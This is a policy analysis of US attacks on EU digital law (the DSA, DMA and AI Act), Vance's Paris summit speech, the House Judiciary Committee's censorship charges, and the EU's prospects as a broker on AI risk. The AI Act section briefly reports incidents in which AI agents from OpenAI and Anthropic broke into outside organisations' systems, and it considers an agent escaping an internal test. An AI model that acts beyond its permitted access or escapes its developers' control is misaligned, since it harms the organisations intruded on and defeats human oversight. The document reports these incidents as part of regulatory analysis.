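# US hostility to EU digital regulation and Europe's chances of brokering on AI risk

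## EU digital law and what a broker on AI risk needs

The European Union regulates online platforms through the Digital Services Act (DSA), digital competition through the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and artificial intelligence through the AI Act. Since early 2025 the Trump administration has attacked these laws as censorship or as barriers to American trade, and has threatened tariffs over them.

The US-EU dispute over digital law bears on AI risk, the danger that highly capable AI systems do large-scale harm, either because people misuse them (for example, in a cyberattack) or because their developers lose control of them. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading systems. Their governments are rivals, and rivals sometimes need a third party to get them talking. The EU is a plausible broker because it has a law on AI, a market that developers want and diplomatic relations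 with both governments. It is much less clear whether it can broker talks while the US government attacks its laws. That depends on whether the US government still thinks the EU is worth talking to about AI risk.

"Brussels" here means the EU institutions, above all the European Commission (the EU's executive), not the member states' governments, which conduct their own diplomacy. "Washington" means the US federal executive, not Congress.

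### Three laws that critics run together

The three laws differ in purpose, in whom they bind and in what a company can lose under them, and only the AI Act has much to do with AI risk. American critics often treat them as a single body of "EU digital regulation".

The DSA concerns illegal content and the wider effects of platforms on society. It covers nearly all kinds of online intermediaries, from marketplaces and app stores to social networks. The heaviest duties fall on services with at least 45 million users in the EU, a tenth of the population, according to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* questions and answers. These very large platforms and search engines must assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, including risks to elections and public debate. They must also share data with researchers and let users decide whether to receive personalised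 recommendations. The Commission supervises them directly and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. National authorities supervise smaller services, and national law sets the penalties, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Services Act* overview.

The DSA sets common rules for detecting, flagging and removing content that other EU laws or national laws forbid. It lists no forbidden opinions, and the European Commission says it does not define what is illegal online. It also preserves a ban on forcing platforms to monitor everything users post. The duty to reduce risks to society is looser, because a post can damage an election without breaking any law. Critics have a stronger case for calling that duty censorship.

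The DMA is competition law. It applies to very large platforms that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers", roughly those that businesses can hardly avoid if they want to reach customers. Once designated, a gatekeeper has six months to comply with a list of duties. For example, it may not rank its own products above those of rivals, and it must let users uninstall preinstalled apps. The Commission designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft in September 2023 and added Booking in May 2024. Only ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has neither an American headquarters nor an American parent, which helps explain why Washington regards the law as aimed at American firms. The Commission enforces the law and can impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeat offence, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Markets Act* overview.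 Three violations within eight years can lead to a market investigation and, the Commission warns, an order to sell part of the business.

The AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, sets conditions for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. These are large models that can perform many tasks and that companies use to build chatbots and agents. The chapter applies to any provider that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

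Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* text. That percentage is half the DSA's maximum and less than a third of the DMA's, though the chapter on these models is the one closest to AI risk. Press reports such as The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) give the penalty as 7% of global turnover, but that maximum applies to the banned practices. Before fining a provider, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

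### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The AI Act classifies general-purpose models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps, such as one multiplication). A model that can generate language counts as general-purpose above 10^23 operations, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Above 10^25, a hundred times more, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Based on a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, the Commission has said that a training run on that scale costs tens of millions of euros.

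The computation used to train a model is a rough proxy for how dangerous it is. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, the Commission can also classify a model below the computation threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, and it can change the threshold. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to changing it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to and tens of models looked likely to cross the threshold within months.

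Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, under the European Commission's *Article 53* text. The duties that concern AI risk come in *Article 55* and bind only providers of models with systemic risk:

- They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
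- They must assess and reduce systemic risks. The act defines these by their effects on the EU market or on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
- They must secure the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and intrusion.

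A company can show that it complies with these duties by following the voluntary code of practice of July 2025 or by satisfying the Commission in some other way. Amendments of July 2026 gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk systems but did not defer these duties (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, 2026).

The duties applied from August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff at that point, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August the office sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). After AI agents belonging to the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' systems, a Commission spokesman,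 Thomas Regnier, told reporters on 11 September that in extreme cases Brussels could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which cites the news agency AFP. By mid-October the EU was investigating both companies, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026).

Constantin noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers dispute whether the act covers such incidents. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, which gives a company an obvious defence when an agent escapes from an internal test. However, the duty in *Article 55* to assess systemic risks includes risks that stem from a model's development. The AI Office has the power to act on AI risk, but nobody yet knows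 how far that power extends to these incidents, which are the kind that matters most.

The reporting duty may matter more for diplomacy than the fines, because it gives Brussels information about failures in American models that other governments would like to have. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* suggests, as one option for the United States, requiring companies to tell US authorities about any incident they report to the EU. Brussels could not simply hand these reports to Beijing, because the act's confidentiality rules protect them, including any trade secrets they contain, but it could still enter talks on AI risk knowing more than most other governments.

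### What the two sides had before 2025

Under President Biden, the US and the EU discussed AI mainly through the Trade and Technology Council, which first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021. The US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative chaired it with two executive vice-presidents of the European Commission. It had ten working groups.

One of those groups dealt with online platforms. In the council's founding text, the White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021), the two sides named "illegal and harmful content and their algorithmic amplification" as a common concern. In contrast to its later stance, Washington was offering to work with Brussels on the problem that the DSA addresses. The two sides also agreed that cooperation would leave each side's regulatory autonomy intact, so the council could not bind anyone. Jeanmaire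 (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, called the council the premier platform for transatlantic coordination on these subjects but thought that its non-binding nature limited its impact.

The Trade and Technology Council's main product on AI was the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI*, published in December 2022. The EU and the US planned to set up three expert groups, on terminology, on standards and tools, and on monitoring risks. They intended to build a public repository of methods for measuring whether an AI system is trustworthy, a tracker of existing and emerging risks that would draw on data about real incidents, and tests whose results each side could use. They admitted that they differed over who should be responsible for assessing risk, over possible legal responsibility for managing it, and over the balance between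 regulation and voluntary measures. The roadmap was a way of working around these differences, which make up most of the gap between the AI Act and the American approach.

The council's work on AI had modest results. The European Commission's one-page *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap* (2023) records officials stressing that both sides kept full autonomy and that the council would not produce standards. By the sixth ministerial meeting, in Leuven in April 2024, the experts had agreed and updated a list of AI terms with joint definitions. The AI passage of the meeting's communiqué, the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), does not mention a finished repository or a tracker. The council's firmer achievements were outside AI, in an early-warning arrangement for disruptions to chip supplies and work on a common charging standard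 for heavy electric vehicles.

The Leuven meeting did open a channel closer to AI risk. The AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body (renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025), committed to a dialogue on benchmarks, potential risks and future technological trends. Their directors, Lucilla Sioli and Elizabeth Kelly, led the first session in Washington on 11 July 2024. It covered watermarking of AI-generated content, government computing infrastructure, and AI for the public good, such as weather modelling, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024). Watermarking is relevant to deception by synthetic images and text, but the other topics were ordinary scientific cooperation and had little bearing on how to handle a model that can run a cyberattack. In November the AI Office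 also joined the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco, where synthetic content was again on the programme, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024).

The US and the EU treated China as a shared problem in these talks. In the *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* of December 2022, published by the US trade representative's office, they planned to keep "building a shared understanding of China's economic and industrial directives" and to coordinate action to reduce their dependencies. Washington listened to Brussels in those years partly because the two were aligned on China.

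### Brokers, interlocutors and four tests

A broker is a third party that brings two rivals to talk, carries proposals between them or drafts terms that both can accept. In 1980 and 1981, Algeria carried messages between the United States and Iran, which had no diplomatic relations, and helped to settle the crisis over the American hostages in Tehran. An interlocutor has the lesser role of a party that another government consults on a subject because it expects the talks to matter. A government can be an interlocutor without being a broker, as the EU was in the Trade and Technology Council. Washington consulted the EU on AI for more than three years, but the council's statements gave it no role in carrying anything to Beijing.

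Four questions help compare the episodes since February 2025. They are a working device rather than an established theory of mediation.

To act as a broker on AI risk, Brussels first needs access to Washington so that it can deliver proposals. Before 2025, it had regularly scheduled access at cabinet level.

A broker on AI risk also needs the subject to come up in those talks. If two governments meet every month but discuss only tariffs and chips, the broker has nothing on AI risk to relay between them. The earlier record is mixed. "Potential risks" were on the agenda in April 2024, but three months later the officials spent much of their time on computing infrastructure and the weather.

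Brussels also needs the freedom to talk to Beijing about AI without a penalty from Washington. If Washington punishes such talks, Brussels can speak to only one of the rivals and becomes that rival's envoy. The council's statements give little evidence of whether Brussels has this freedom, because they were about acting together on China.

The last test is reliability, meaning whether Brussels holds its positions under pressure. If one rival can move the broker with a threat, the other has no reason to trust the terms it drafts. The most likely threat is tariffs, which Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 allows against foreign practices that Washington finds unreasonable or discriminatory. Reliability can conflict with access, since Brussels may have less access to Washington if it refuses to soften its laws, but softening them to get a meeting would show Beijing how easily it gives in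 to pressure.

All four tests assess Brussels largely from the American side. A broker needs China's consent just as much, and Brussels could pass all four and still find Beijing uninterested.

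## Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, February 2025

Vice President J. D. Vance set out the new US administration's view of AI on 11 February 2025, three weeks after President Trump took office. He was speaking to foreign leaders at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which France co-hosted with India. The summit was the third in a series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and South Korea continued in Seoul in May 2024.

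The first two summits were about the safety of advanced AI. France had changed the focus before Vance arrived, and he pushed further in the same direction. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and attract investment. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, whereas Britain had capped its summit at 100 people from 30 countries.

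### What Vance argued

Vance began by saying that he had not come to talk about AI safety. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said, according to the transcript *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said that conferences on new technology tended to be "too risk averse" and that AI called for the opposite attitude. Later he said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He was arguing about priorities and did not try to show that the risks discussed at Bletchley Park were unreal.

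Vance made two arguments against regulation. The first was that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" by deterring the people who take risks in it. He credited America's open regulatory environment for its lead in investment, and cited an estimate that AI spending would reach about $700 billion in 2028, more than half of it in the United States.

His second argument was that governments should ask whether a proposed safety rule serves the public or the companies that already dominate the market, since those companies are very often the ones asking for regulation. This is the more serious argument, because it gives a reason to distrust calls for safety even from the people who know the technology best. But it fits the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models rather badly. The heaviest duties there apply to models that cost tens of millions of euros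 to train, so they mostly burden the dominant companies themselves.

Vance then spent about a minute of his fifteen-minute speech on European law. He said he was troubled by reports that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws on US tech companies". He said America "cannot and will not accept that" and called such a move a terrible mistake for those countries too, but he threatened no specific penalty.

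Vance attacked the DSA for the "massive regulations it created about taking down content and policing so-called misinformation". He said that protecting a child from an online predator was very different from preventing an adult from reading an opinion that a government considers misinformation. Whether the DSA does the latter is disputed. He also attacked the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, saying that it burdened smaller firms with endless compliance costs and that some of them simply blocked European users.

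Vance also applied his free-speech argument to AI systems. He recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, and promised that American-made AI would be free of ideological bias and would never restrict citizens' free speech. He was treating social media moderation and AI model design as one problem, in which somebody in authority decides what people may see. Someone who holds that view may well take "AI safety" to mean content control, even when a European official means tests for dangerous capabilities.

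Near the end of the speech, Vance warned that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He reminded his audience of cheap, subsidised cameras and 5G equipment, and said that partnering with such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, took him to be referring to it. A month before the speech, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a capable reasoning model free of charge, and shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia had fallen 17%.

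### European law, AI risk or both

Vance's detailed complaints about European law concerned speech and privacy, and neither of the laws he named has much to do with AI risk. He never mentioned the AI Act, the one European law that obliges companies to test powerful models for dangerous behaviour. His general remarks about excessive regulation plainly covered it, though, and the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported the speech that way.

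Vance was brief and dismissive about AI risk, but he conceded that some AI capabilities are dangerous when he promised to work with allies to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He closed by saying that his position did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but added that "focus matters".

Just before that line, Vance told a story that helps to explain which concerns he had in mind. He had been shown the sabre of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution, and he described such weapons as dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". The comparison implies that the danger of AI depends on who has it, which covers misuse and rivalry with China. It leaves out the possibility that developers lose control of a system, since a sabre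 does not act on its own. This omission is awkward for a broker, because loss of control is the danger that Washington and Beijing most clearly share an interest in avoiding.

Vance rejected two European laws and the idea that safety should be the main subject of international talks on AI, but he still offered Brussels a partnership on American terms. He said that America wanted to work with everyone in the room, and he asked "our European friends, in particular" to look at AI with optimism.

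### The European reply and the declaration

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke directly after Vance, who had left the hall. CSIS saw his exit as a symbol of how far apart the two sides were, and found this odd because she too talked about action and optimism.

*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (von der Leyen, 2025) is mostly about investment. Von der Leyen said the Commission would add €50 billion to the €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged, and would help to build very large computing centres, modelled on the CERN physics laboratory and open to researchers from around the world. She did not mention Vance or the DSA. She defended the AI Act on the grounds that AI "has to be safe" and that one set of safety rules is better for business than 27 national ones. She then promised to cut "red tape"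 to make compliance easier.

Bortoletto (2025), in *Von der Leyen’s “European way” to artificial intelligence*, wrote that Brussels "appeared to align with Washington". Birchard (2025), in *How EU wants to change AI, big tech image amid US pressure*, likewise described the EU as trying to shed its reputation as a regulator while the Trump administration criticised its rules. The timing makes it hard to call von der Leyen's promise to cut red tape a concession to Vance, since she was reading a prepared text. She also had her own reason for making it, as she wanted Europe to become a leading "AI continent". In his closing address, Macron also favoured less bureaucracy but said that AI needed rules if people were to trust it.

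The summit ended with a declaration that the United States and Britain declined to sign. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60 signatories, among them China, India, the EU and the African Union Commission. They committed to narrowing digital divides, making AI sustainable "for people and the planet" and coordinating international governance. On safety, they praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. The only AI risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", which is close to what Vance had just called "so-called misinformation".

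Washington did not explain its refusal at the time, as Reuters and the Law Gazette noted. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, describes the objection to diversity language as widespread speculation. Nobody in the administration seems to have given these reasons publicly, so they are probable rather than established.

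Britain did explain its refusal to sign, and its objection was that the declaration did too little. A government spokesperson said that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it hard to identify what in the text the government disagreed with. The trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed the decision, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

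The American refusal to sign the declaration is weak evidence of hostility to work on AI risk, because the declaration contained very little of that work. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had urged countries not to sign, because it thought the text vague and unambitious.

### The case for the speech and the case against

The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of "European-style, risk-averse, speech-limiting" regulation. R Street, an American free-market think tank, favours "permissionless innovation", the principle that developers should be free to release products without first proving them safe and governments should intervene when actual harms appear. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the change as "much-needed" because the earlier summits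 had treated AI as inherently a safety issue.

The strongest version of this case is that governments cannot foresee which harms will occur, so rules written early are likely to target the wrong ones. The damage from such mistakes is hard to see because it consists of products that nobody built. The case is persuasive for ordinary uses of AI, where mistakes come to light and companies can correct them, but much weaker for very large or irreversible harms, because waiting for evidence of those means waiting until they happen.

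CSIS noted that the most advanced models had become far more capable since the Bletchley Park summit, which increased both the risks and the need for safeguards. RUSI said the safety community had come to Paris expecting priorities to change, but also expecting some respect for the process begun at Bletchley. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Much of this criticism was of the summit as a whole, and France deserves as much of it as Vance does. Discussion of losing control of AI had moved to side events organised by researchers and campaigners, and the leaders, including the Europeans, said little about it.

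### From speech to policy

Rumours were already circulating during the summit that Washington would drop "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. Within days, Britain renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

The centre's mission changed along with its name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that it would concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The institute had opened a technical dialogue with the EU's AI Office a year earlier, but its duties now included resisting the kind of law that the AI Office enforces. However, Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that the centre still convenes the international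 network of safety institutes.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the same division. It called for CAISI to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks. But Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes the plan's criticism that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. One of the plan's policy actions was to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

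Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, went further at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. He spoke the day before the UN was due to launch its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly forum with no binding powers. Kratsios told the council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", Axios (2025) reported. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, he also called concern about existential risk (the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) an "ideological fixation".

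This was a harder position than Vance's in Paris. Vance had asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI instead of strangling it, so he allowed that there might be good ones. CSIS points out that American officials had not explicitly rejected global governance at that time, and that the United States was alone at the UN in pushing back. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* approvingly describes Kratsios's speech as a respectful but firm notice that the UN would not dictate American policy. The United States also called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive" in a statement to the UN committee on disarmament the same year.

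The National Security Strategy of December 2025 dealt more with Europe than with AI. It warned that the continent faced "civilizational erasure", accused the EU and other transnational bodies of undermining political liberty, and urged Europe to give up its "regulatory suffocation". It also aimed to cultivate resistance within European nations to Europe's present course. Vance had attacked two EU laws, but ten months later formal American strategy treated the EU itself as part of the problem, which leaves Europe in a worse position to broker on AI risk.

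At the next summit in the series, in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios credited Vance with turning the conversation from safety to opportunity. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he repeated that the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI" and said that governance "must be local". He argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects incumbents and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He criticised the UN's forum by name, but nothing run by the EU. Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents later that year made "speculative" a less accurate description of the risks.

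Yet the United States signed the New Delhi declaration. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists it among the endorsers, with China, the EU and Britain, and Brookings confirms this. About 90 countries and organisations joined. The declaration calls "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" a foundation for public trust, but it is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, and the cooperation it describes is voluntary and non-binding. Brookings concludes that Washington may accept such commitments while still opposing binding rules and new institutions. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, gave this reading some support in June 2026. According to Nextgov, he said the administration was discussing, but had not decided, whether to coordinate with other countries on "real-world harms" such as cyberattacks and deepfakes.

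India wrote the New Delhi text, which both the United States and China signed. Drafting terms that two rivals can accept is part of a broker's work, and France had not managed it a year earlier, when China signed but the United States did not. India, however, had no AI law that frightened American companies, and its text covered an undemanding subject and asked for very little.

### The four tests after Paris

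EU leaders still had access to the US government at the highest level. On the day of the speech, hours after the White House had announced tariffs on steel and aluminium, Vance met von der Leyen and the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, at the American ambassador's residence in Paris. He told them, "We care a lot about Europe," and von der Leyen praised the "optimism" of his speech (Liboreiro, 2025, *'We care a lot about Europe,' Vance tells von der Leyen*). A meeting on the margins of a summit is less useful to a broker than the Trade and Technology Council's regular sessions had been, but it shows that Vance was still willing to talk to EU lawmakers despite his dislike of European law.

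There is no sign that Vance and von der Leyen talked about AI risk. The White House's *Vice President JD Vance Meets With European Commission President* (2025) lists Ukraine, security, trade and energy, and does not mention AI. According to Interfax's *European Commission president, U.S. vice president discuss Ukraine* (2025), the Commission's account has one line on AI, in which von der Leyen stressed that the EU wanted AI to benefit everyone and its market to stay open. Official accounts are selective, so the subject may have come up, but neither side reported discussing AI's dangers even though both had come to Paris for a summit on AI.

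This seems to have had less to do with hostility to EU regulation than with the administration's reluctance in 2025 to discuss AI risk in any international forum. Washington was at least as hard on the UN, which cannot fine American companies. The EU would have met the same reluctance even without the DSA.

Vance's examples in his warning against authoritarian partners were about buying equipment. He did not object to diplomatic talks with Beijing on AI risk or threaten a penalty for them. The EU signed the Paris declaration alongside China, and in the private meeting, Liboreiro reports, the EU and US shared complaints about Chinese economic practices. Brussels could do both because neither involved carrying a proposal between Washington and Beijing, so its freedom to do that remained untested.

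Von der Leyen's reliability is the hardest to judge from a single day. She defended the AI Act to the leaders who had just heard Vance, and she kept the EU's signature on a declaration that Washington refused to sign. But she did not mention the DSA, the law he had attacked most sharply, and she promised to cut red tape without saying which rules would go. Beijing could have taken that promise as routine simplification or as the start of a retreat, depending on what Brussels did once Washington attached penalties to its threats.

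## The Digital Services Act and the charge of censorship

Vance criticised the DSA only briefly in Paris, but by the end of 2025 Republicans in Congress had built a detailed case against it, and Washington was punishing individual Europeans over it. The Republicans' central charge is that the law makes platforms remove lawful speech by Americans in the United States. This gives Washington a stronger reason to intervene than the charge that Europe censors its own citizens.

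The charge also affects how US officials receive European arguments about AI. The DSA requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the AI Act uses the same phrase for the dangers of the most capable models. A US official who thinks the phrase is a cover for censorship in the DSA is unlikely to trust it in the AI Act.

### The American argument

Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee set out the fullest version of the argument in *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (July 2025) and extended it in *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (February 2026). They drew on internal documents that the committee had subpoenaed from technology companies.

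The staff start with Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under a recital, an explanatory passage that precedes the articles, platforms should also consider "information which is not illegal". The staff argue that companies will remove lawful posts to avoid the risk of a fine. Most large platforms apply one set of rules everywhere, so those posts disappear in the United States too.

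In the second report, the staff add that platforms have little choice but to use a single set of rules. Applying different rules in each country would be immensely expensive, and a platform would have to know every user's location, which threatens privacy. Users could also evade the rules with a virtual private network, software that disguises their location.

In August 2025, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, took up the argument in letters to more than a dozen companies, including Apple, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and X. According to the FTC, he warned that the DSA and two British laws might push them to censor Americans or weaken encryption, and that doing so might be illegal. Ridgway, Simon and colleagues (2025) explain in *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* that, under this legal theory, a company that applies policies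 designed for the DSA to users in the United States could be committing an unfair or deceptive practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act. According to TechRadar's *FTC calls on big tech to resist UK and EU demands*, Ferguson suspected that foreign governments were counting on companies' wish to simplify their operations.

In his letter, Ferguson told companies not to apply European rules to Americans. That assumes they can keep separate rules for Europe and the US, but the committee's staff say that in practice they cannot. If Ferguson is right, the DSA does not force companies to use a single worldwide rulebook, and those that do have chosen it for convenience. Even so, the cost of keeping separate rules gives Brussels some influence over what Americans can post, whether or not Brussels wants it.

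### What the law orders and what companies decide

National authorities can order a platform to act against a specific post that is illegal under EU or national law. Under Article 9 of the DSA, they must limit the order geographically to what is strictly necessary, but that does not rule out worldwide removal. In 2019, before the DSA, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case against Facebook that EU law did not stop a national court from ordering the company to remove a defamatory post worldwide. The committee is therefore right that a European order can affect what Americans see online, though only if the content is illegal under EU or national law.

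The DSA gives platforms more choice over lawful content than the committee's staff suggest. The staff wrote that platforms "ultimately must remove" whatever European regulators consider misleading or hateful. Article 35 lets a company choose among possible measures, such as changing its terms of service, recommendation system or handling of advertising, and does not order it to remove such content. A platform could leave a false claim about an election online but label it or stop recommending it.

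This does not fully answer the critics, because the European Commission decides afterwards whether the measures were good enough. Its 2024 guidelines on elections asked platforms to make disinformation less prominent, which can limit a post's audience almost as much as deleting it. The guidelines were nominally voluntary. But Prabhat Agarwal, the Commission's head of DSA enforcement, told companies that if they departed from the guidelines they would need "equal or better" alternatives, according to Meta's notes, which the committee obtained.

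The staff are less convincing about Article 21, which lets certified outside bodies settle disputes over moderation. They argue that it encourages censorship because a platform that loses has to pay the costs. However, users can follow the same procedure to challenge the removal of their posts, and the platform pays if they win, so the rule also gives platforms a reason to leave posts up.

The committee's Democratic members answered the first report in *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*. They compared the DSA to American laws on copyright and child sexual abuse material, which also make companies remove illegal content. The comparison is fair for illegal content, but it leaves out the duties that cover lawful speech. In *The Censorship Alarm Is Ringing in the Wrong Direction*, Public Knowledge, a US digital rights group, argues that Congress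 should deal with threats to free speech at home. That may be good advice, but it does not show that the committee is wrong about Europe.

Legal scholars disagree about the charge. Kaye (2026), a law professor and former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, rejects it in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters*: "There is no censorship. There is no complex. There is no viewpoint discrimination." He is persuasive about the text of the DSA, which singles out no political opinion, but too sweeping about how officials have behaved. Dawn Nunziato, a legal scholar whom the House Judiciary Committee cites, predicted in 2023 that platforms would "alter their globally applicable terms of service" because of the DSA and restrict speech worldwide.

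### The committee's examples

The committee's best document supports Nunziato's prediction. In March 2024, TikTok summarised a revision of its worldwide community guidelines and recorded that the changes were "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act (DSA)". The new rules restricted "coded statements" that "normalize inequitable treatment", along with misinformation that undermines public trust. These vague categories include much speech that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects from restriction by the US government. The document is good evidence that the DSA changed what one Chinese-owned company let Americans post, but it does not show that the Commission asked for those particular rules.

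The evidence about what the Commission wanted is more mixed. On 7 May 2025 it held a closed workshop on the DSA for platforms and campaign groups. One exercise presented "we need to take back our country" as an example of illegal hate speech. The committee's staff call this a common political statement that platforms must now censor. The case was hypothetical, and the Commission was not ordering anyone to remove a real post, but a regulator that teaches with such an example encourages companies to remove too much. The staff also quote the Commission as recommending "continuous review of [global] community guidelines", but they added the word "global" themselves, and their argument depends on it.

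The first report relies heavily on requests from national authorities. A Polish research institute flagged a TikTok post that said electric cars were neither ecological nor economical. German authorities classified a post on X calling for the deportation of foreign criminals as incitement to hatred. In both cases officials treated an ordinary political opinion as a matter for moderators. This is a problem for defenders of the law, although neither request came from the Commission.

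On 11 June 2023, French police asked X to remove a satirical post about immigration from an account based in the United States. This request is the closest to the committee's central charge, but the DSA cannot have been the reason for it, because the law's duties did not apply to X until late August of that year.

Some examples do involve the Commission and American speech directly. According to the House Judiciary Committee's second report, Commission staff asked TikTok in November 2021 how it would fight disinformation about vaccinating children that was starting in the United States. A year later they asked several platforms why an American documentary about vaccines was still online, and YouTube replied that it had removed the film. The DSA's duties did not yet apply when staff made these requests. In 2022 the platforms were working with the Commission under a voluntary code on disinformation,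 though Google staff wrote privately in 2023 that they had no real choice but to join such schemes. In May 2024 Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, met TikTok's chief executive in California. TikTok asked whether she wanted to discuss preparations for just the European elections or for the American one as well, and the Commission answered "both".

The most damaging example is a letter of 12 August 2024 from Thierry Breton, then the internal market commissioner, to X's owner, Elon Musk. Musk was about to interview Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, live on X. Breton warned of "spillovers" into the EU and said that the Commission would not hesitate to "make full use" of its powers under the DSA. The Commission said Breton had sent the letter without approval, and he resigned the following month. By disowning the letter, Brussels came close to conceding that a commissioner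 had used the DSA to threaten a company over a political conversation in the United States.

These documents show that the DSA has affected at least one platform's worldwide rules and that Commission officials have taken an interest in American speech more than once. They do not show how many lawful posts by Americans have been removed as a result, which is the most useful number for judging how serious the problem is.

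### From a visa policy to a fine

On 28 May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio made the charge of censorship grounds for visa restrictions. In *Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy Targeting Foreign Nationals Who Censor Americans*, he accused foreign officials of "flagrant censorship actions" against American companies and residents over whom they had no authority. Under the policy, it is unacceptable for foreign officials to demand that American platforms "adopt global content moderation policies", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which records changes to US immigration rules.

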